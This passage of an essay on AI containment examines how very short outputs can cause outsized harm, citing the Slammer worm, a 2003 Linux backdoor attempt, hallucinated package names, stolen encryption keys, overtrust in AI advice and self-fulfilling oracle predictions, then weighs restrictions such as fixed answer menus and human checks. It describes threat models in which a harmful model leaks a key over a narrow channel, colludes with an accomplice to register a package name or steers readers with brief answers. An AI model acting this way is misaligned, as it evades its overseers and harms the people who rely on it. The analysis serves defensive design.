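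The hardest part is deciding which outputs belong to the same task. Glukhov's attacker asked questions that looked unrelated to anything dangerous, and the prompts in a distillation campaign look like normal work until someone notices tens of thousands of similar ones. Counting all output, whatever its subject, avoids this problem, but useful answers then count toward the same limit. A reader with a lifetime limit of 100 bits would reach it before the end of a 20-word sentence, so no chat service could operate under it. Such a limit could suit an oracle that answers a few important questions from a fixed list, for a small group of readers, before its operators shut it down.

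## How much harm one short output can set off

A single answer within such a limit can have a very large effect, because the receiver may supply almost everything else needed to produce that effect. A computer may run the answer as a program or use a name in it to find other material. The answer may also be a key that unlocks something, or someone may base a decision on it. The selection bound limits the probability that a short list contains a harmful message, but not the damage that message would do.

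### Programs that a machine runs

On 25 January 2003, SQL Slammer, a program that copied itself from computer to computer, spread across the internet. It was 376 bytes long, or about 3,000 bits, which is as much information as 550 words of English. With its addressing data, it fitted into a single 404-byte packet. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found that it infected over 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. They counted almost 75,000 infected machines in the first half hour and believed the true number was higher.

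Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software. A vulnerable machine that received the packet ran it, then sent copies to random addresses as fast as its connection allowed. CAIDA, a research organisation that tracked the outbreak, estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. At that rate, one infected machine becomes 75,000 in a little over two minutes. After about three minutes, the infected machines were sending more than 55 million packets, or about 22 GB, a second.

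Slammer spread faster because it was short. Code Red, a 4-kilobyte worm from 2001, had to open a connection to each target and wait for a reply, and the number of copies took 37 minutes to double. Slammer fitted into one packet and needed no reply. Two programming mistakes made each copy skip large parts of the internet, but different copies skipped different parts.

The program did harm only by overloading networks, and contained no instructions to steal or delete anything. The overload led to cancelled flights, failed cash machines and problems with an emergency-call system near Seattle. A sender who knew in advance which machines were vulnerable could have spread the program even faster. Staniford, Moore and colleagues simulated such an attack in *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* and found that a worm could reach 95% of a million vulnerable machines in about half a second.

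A change to a program that people already run can be much smaller. In November 2003, someone broke into a server that held a copy of the source code of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and added two lines. Freedom to Tinker's *The Linux Backdoor Attempt of 2003* (2013) explains that the lines looked like a routine check for an invalid request. Part of the check seemed to test whether the user's ID number was zero, which belongs to the administrator, who has full control of the machine. But the programming language C compares values with two equals signs and assigns them with one. The new code had only one, so it set the user's ID to zero. Any program on the machine could have gained full control by making that particular invalid request.

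Larry McVoy, whose company made the system that held the master copy, noticed the change because it had no record of approval. When another developer pointed out what the single equals sign did, McVoy (2003) replied in the mailing-list thread *Re: BK2CVS problem*, "Good eyes, I missed that." Andreas Dilger (2003) wrote in the same thread that the change was discovered thanks to extra checks McVoy had added to the copying process. Comparing records had caught a change whose danger an expert missed when reading the code. The lines never reached the master copy, so the case shows how small a dangerous change can be, but not how much harm it would have done.

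### Names that lead to something larger

A name or web address in a message takes only a few characters but can lead to material of any size. Whoever controls that material can change it after the message arrives, so even a careful reader may not be able to tell what effect the message will have.

To reuse someone else's code, programmers type the name of a package, and their computer fetches it from a public registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python. Language models sometimes invent package names that sound right. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen traced one invented name, react-codeshift, which blends the names of two real packages. It appeared in a batch of 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents that someone published in October 2025. People copied the files, and the instruction to install this nonexistent package spread to 237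 code repositories.

Eriksen, who works for the security company Aikido, registered the name in January 2026 with an empty package. Automated scanners caused a burst of downloads on the first day. After that, the package was still downloaded one to four times a day, which Eriksen attributes to AI agents following the instructions. An attacker who had registered the name first could have run a program of any size on those agents' machines.

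Such attacks still seem to be rare. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, collected almost 200,000 answers to programming requests from five recent models. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they mentioned didn't exist, and all five models invented the same 104 names. People registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names within about six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

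These models made mistakes, but a model that intended harm could agree on a package name with an accomplice who then registers it, or point to a harmful package that already exists. PyPI lists about 857,000 names, so specifying one takes only about 20 bits.

### Secrets that fit in a sentence

An encryption key is tiny compared with what it protects. NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), which specifies a very widely used encryption method, allows keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits, so the longest fits in 32 bytes. With outgoing data limited to 10 GB a day, stealing 1 TB of weights would take 100 days, but stealing a 256-bit key would take about 0.3 milliseconds. Stretching the key's theft to 100 days would require a limit of about 2.6 bits a day, which is 31 billion times tighter.

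Security researchers faced this problem long before language models. Millen's 1999 paper *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis* reviewed work on hidden channels between programs that aren't allowed to communicate. US government guidance had suggested treating a leak of 100 bits per second as high. Millen asked how long a 512-bit encryption key would stay secret even at one bit per second, and the answer is eight and a half minutes. A thief may not need the whole key. Someone with 88 bits of a 128-bit key has only 2^40 (about a trillion) possibilities left to try, which is well within reach of ordinary computers.

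In 2023, hackers used a single stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the group probably had ties to the Chinese government. The key let them forge the digital passes that prove a user has logged in. It was meant for consumer accounts, but a flaw made it work on business and government accounts too. The hackers got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

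Microsoft issued the key in 2016 and planned to retire it in March 2021, but postponed doing so. When the review came out, the company still didn't know how the hackers had got the key. The case is therefore evidence of how much access one small secret can give, but not of whether a secret could leak through a narrow channel.

### Decisions that follow a yes or a no

A yes-or-no answer has as large an effect as the action the reader takes because of it. The sender's control over the reader depends on how often people follow brief advice that is wrong.

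Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had 420 students answer 30 reasoning questions, each with two possible answers, and then gave them advice from an AI on five of the questions. Some students had a conversation with the AI, while others saw one sentence that named the supposedly correct answer and gave no reasons. The final piece of advice was always wrong, and it concerned a question that the student had answered correctly with an average confidence of 95%. The conversation changed 42% of these answers, and the single sentence, which conveyed only one bit of information about the answer, changed 17%.

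Students learned to ignore a bad adviser only if the researchers told them the right answer after each question. With this feedback, 6% followed the last hint from an adviser that had always been wrong before, compared with 25% for one that had always been right. Without it, the rates were 16% and 19%, too close to distinguish. People who make medical or financial decisions may not learn for months, or ever, whether the advice was good.

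People who are unsure give in far more often. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people played a simulated drone operator. They saw a rapid series of images and had to remember whether a target was an enemy or a civilian. They were only 55% confident on average. A humanoid robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, they reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases and their decision about firing a missile in 61.9%, and the accuracy of their identifications fell from an initial 72.1% to 53.8%.

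Other experiments also found that how often people follow wrong AI advice varies widely. Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) followed it 56% to 65% of the time, depending on how the AI presented it. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people adopted 61% of wrong suggestions and 77% of correct ones. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), quiz teams that started with the right answer gave it up only a little over 10% of the time, even when two AI systems agreed on a wrong one.

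Advice can also make people less likely to take the safe option of not deciding. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked people about obscure details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. In one experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while those who could consult it declined 3%. In another, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. Winning or losing ten cents per answer raised the share of correct answers with the AI to 17%, still about half the 33% that people achieved without it.

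### Answers that make themselves true

An answer can also change the fact it describes. Armstrong and O'Rourke simulated an oracle that predicts the profits of fictional companies whose investors and customers react to the prediction. If a company would have earned u with no prediction, and the oracle publishes the prediction o, its actual profit is

p = 0.7u + 0.6o.

Suppose u is 6. If the oracle publishes 6, the profit is 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8, so the prediction is wrong. Publishing 7.8 instead raises the profit to 8.88. A public prediction is accurate only if it equals the profit it produces:

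o = 4.2 + 0.6o, so 0.4o = 4.2 and o = 10.5.

The oracle can therefore be perfectly accurate and still raise the company's profit by 75%. A stronger reaction produces a larger change. With a factor of 0.9 instead of 0.6, the only accurate prediction would be 42, and with a factor of 1, no accurate prediction would exist.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's condition for a safe question is that giving the answer must not change which answer is best. They call such questions "top answer preserving". Let L be the list of permitted answers, including a blank one, ∅, and let R(o′) be the reward for answer o′. The condition is

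argmax E(R(o′) | o = ∅) = argmax E(R(o′)),

where both sides range over the answers in L. The left side is the answer that would score best if the oracle had given none, and the right side is the one that scores best when people read it. The profit question fails, because the best answer is 6 in the first case and 10.5 in the second.

The same problem can arise with a one-bit answer. Suppose two companies would earn 10 and 9, and an oracle gets a reward for correctly naming the one that will earn more. If being named adds 3 to a company's profit, either answer comes true, so the oracle can choose which company earns more. If being named adds only 0.5, naming the weaker company raises its profit to 9.5, which is still less than 10, so the question is safe.

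Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, which learns only from answers that nobody reads, would predict 6. However long it trains, the actual profit exceeds its public prediction by 0.3u, or 1.8 in this example. The operators also have to hide some answers and wait for the real outcome, so they can't use the oracle for questions whose answers they can't check.

### Whether the reader does the harm

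One objection is that short outputs aren't dangerous, because the receiver does the damage in all these cases, and that receivers should be more careful. Slammer did nothing to machines whose owners had installed Microsoft's patch, which had been available for about six months. An invented package name is harmless to anyone who checks it before installing the package.

The objection is right about where defences can work, since a chatbot that could not send 404 bytes, or a 32-byte key, would be useless for most purposes. But a sender who can predict the receiver's reaction can still trigger it with a short message, whoever is to blame for that reaction.

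Care also helps only if the receiver can tell good outputs from bad ones, which Jones's students could not do reliably without feedback. In the profit example, nobody has to make a mistake, because an investor who expects others to act on the prediction may be right to act on it too.

The role of the receiver suggests that limiting the AI to a short list of answers is better than limiting the length of its output. Operators can then work out what each answer would set off and check the worst case. If a "yes" can only release a payment of up to $1,000, a wrong "yes" can't lose more than $1,000 in that payment, however capable the sender is. This works for a short menu of known actions but not for arbitrary programs, because nobody can list everything such programs might do.

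### Restrictions and what they cost

| Restriction | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed menu of answers | New programs, links and invented names | A wrong or self-fulfilling choice, or a key leaked over many answers | No answers that the operators didn't anticipate |
| No automatic execution | Programs that act before anyone looks | A person runs the program or follows bad advice | People have to do the work that agents would do |
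| No outside links or names | Material that changes after review | Harmful text or code in the output itself | Programmers need approved local copies of everything they use |
| Independent checks | Errors that another source of information can reveal | Errors that the checker shares | Time, and a second source |
| Reversible decisions | Permanent loss from a wrong choice | Harm before the reversal, and leaked secrets | Delay, and no help with urgent choices |

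*PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking package names while a model writes, so that it can't produce one that doesn't exist. This would stop accidental inventions, but it would allow an invented name once an attacker had registered it. Allowing only packages that someone has inspected would be safer, though programmers would have to wait for each new package or update to be inspected.

Network operators could filter out the Slammer worm with little disruption because it used a port, a numbered channel for internet traffic, that few important services needed. Moore and colleagues point out that blocking a port that carries ordinary web traffic might have caused more disruption than the worm. Many sites installed filters within an hour, but by then Slammer had already infected almost every vulnerable machine. A human check has to happen before a program runs if the program can double its spread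 every few seconds.

Checks work best when they don't rely on the output they are checking. The State Department discovered the 2023 email theft through an alert it had built on records of who opened which mailbox. Microsoft provided those records only with a more expensive licence, so many customers couldn't have set up the same alert. For advice, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) proposes combining separate human and AI judgements, which it finds more accurate than showing people the AI's answer. But people have to do the whole task themselves, so the AI saves them no time.

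Being able to reverse a decision helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. A bank can hold a payment for a day, and a programmer can restore an earlier version of a file. Microsoft could replace its stolen key, but the hackers had already used it to read emails. The most reliable way to protect a secret key is to keep it away from the model, for example in a separate device that signs approved requests and never reveals the key. The model can still misuse any request the device will approve, so the operators have to limit those too, and some legitimate work will have to wait for a person to approve it.
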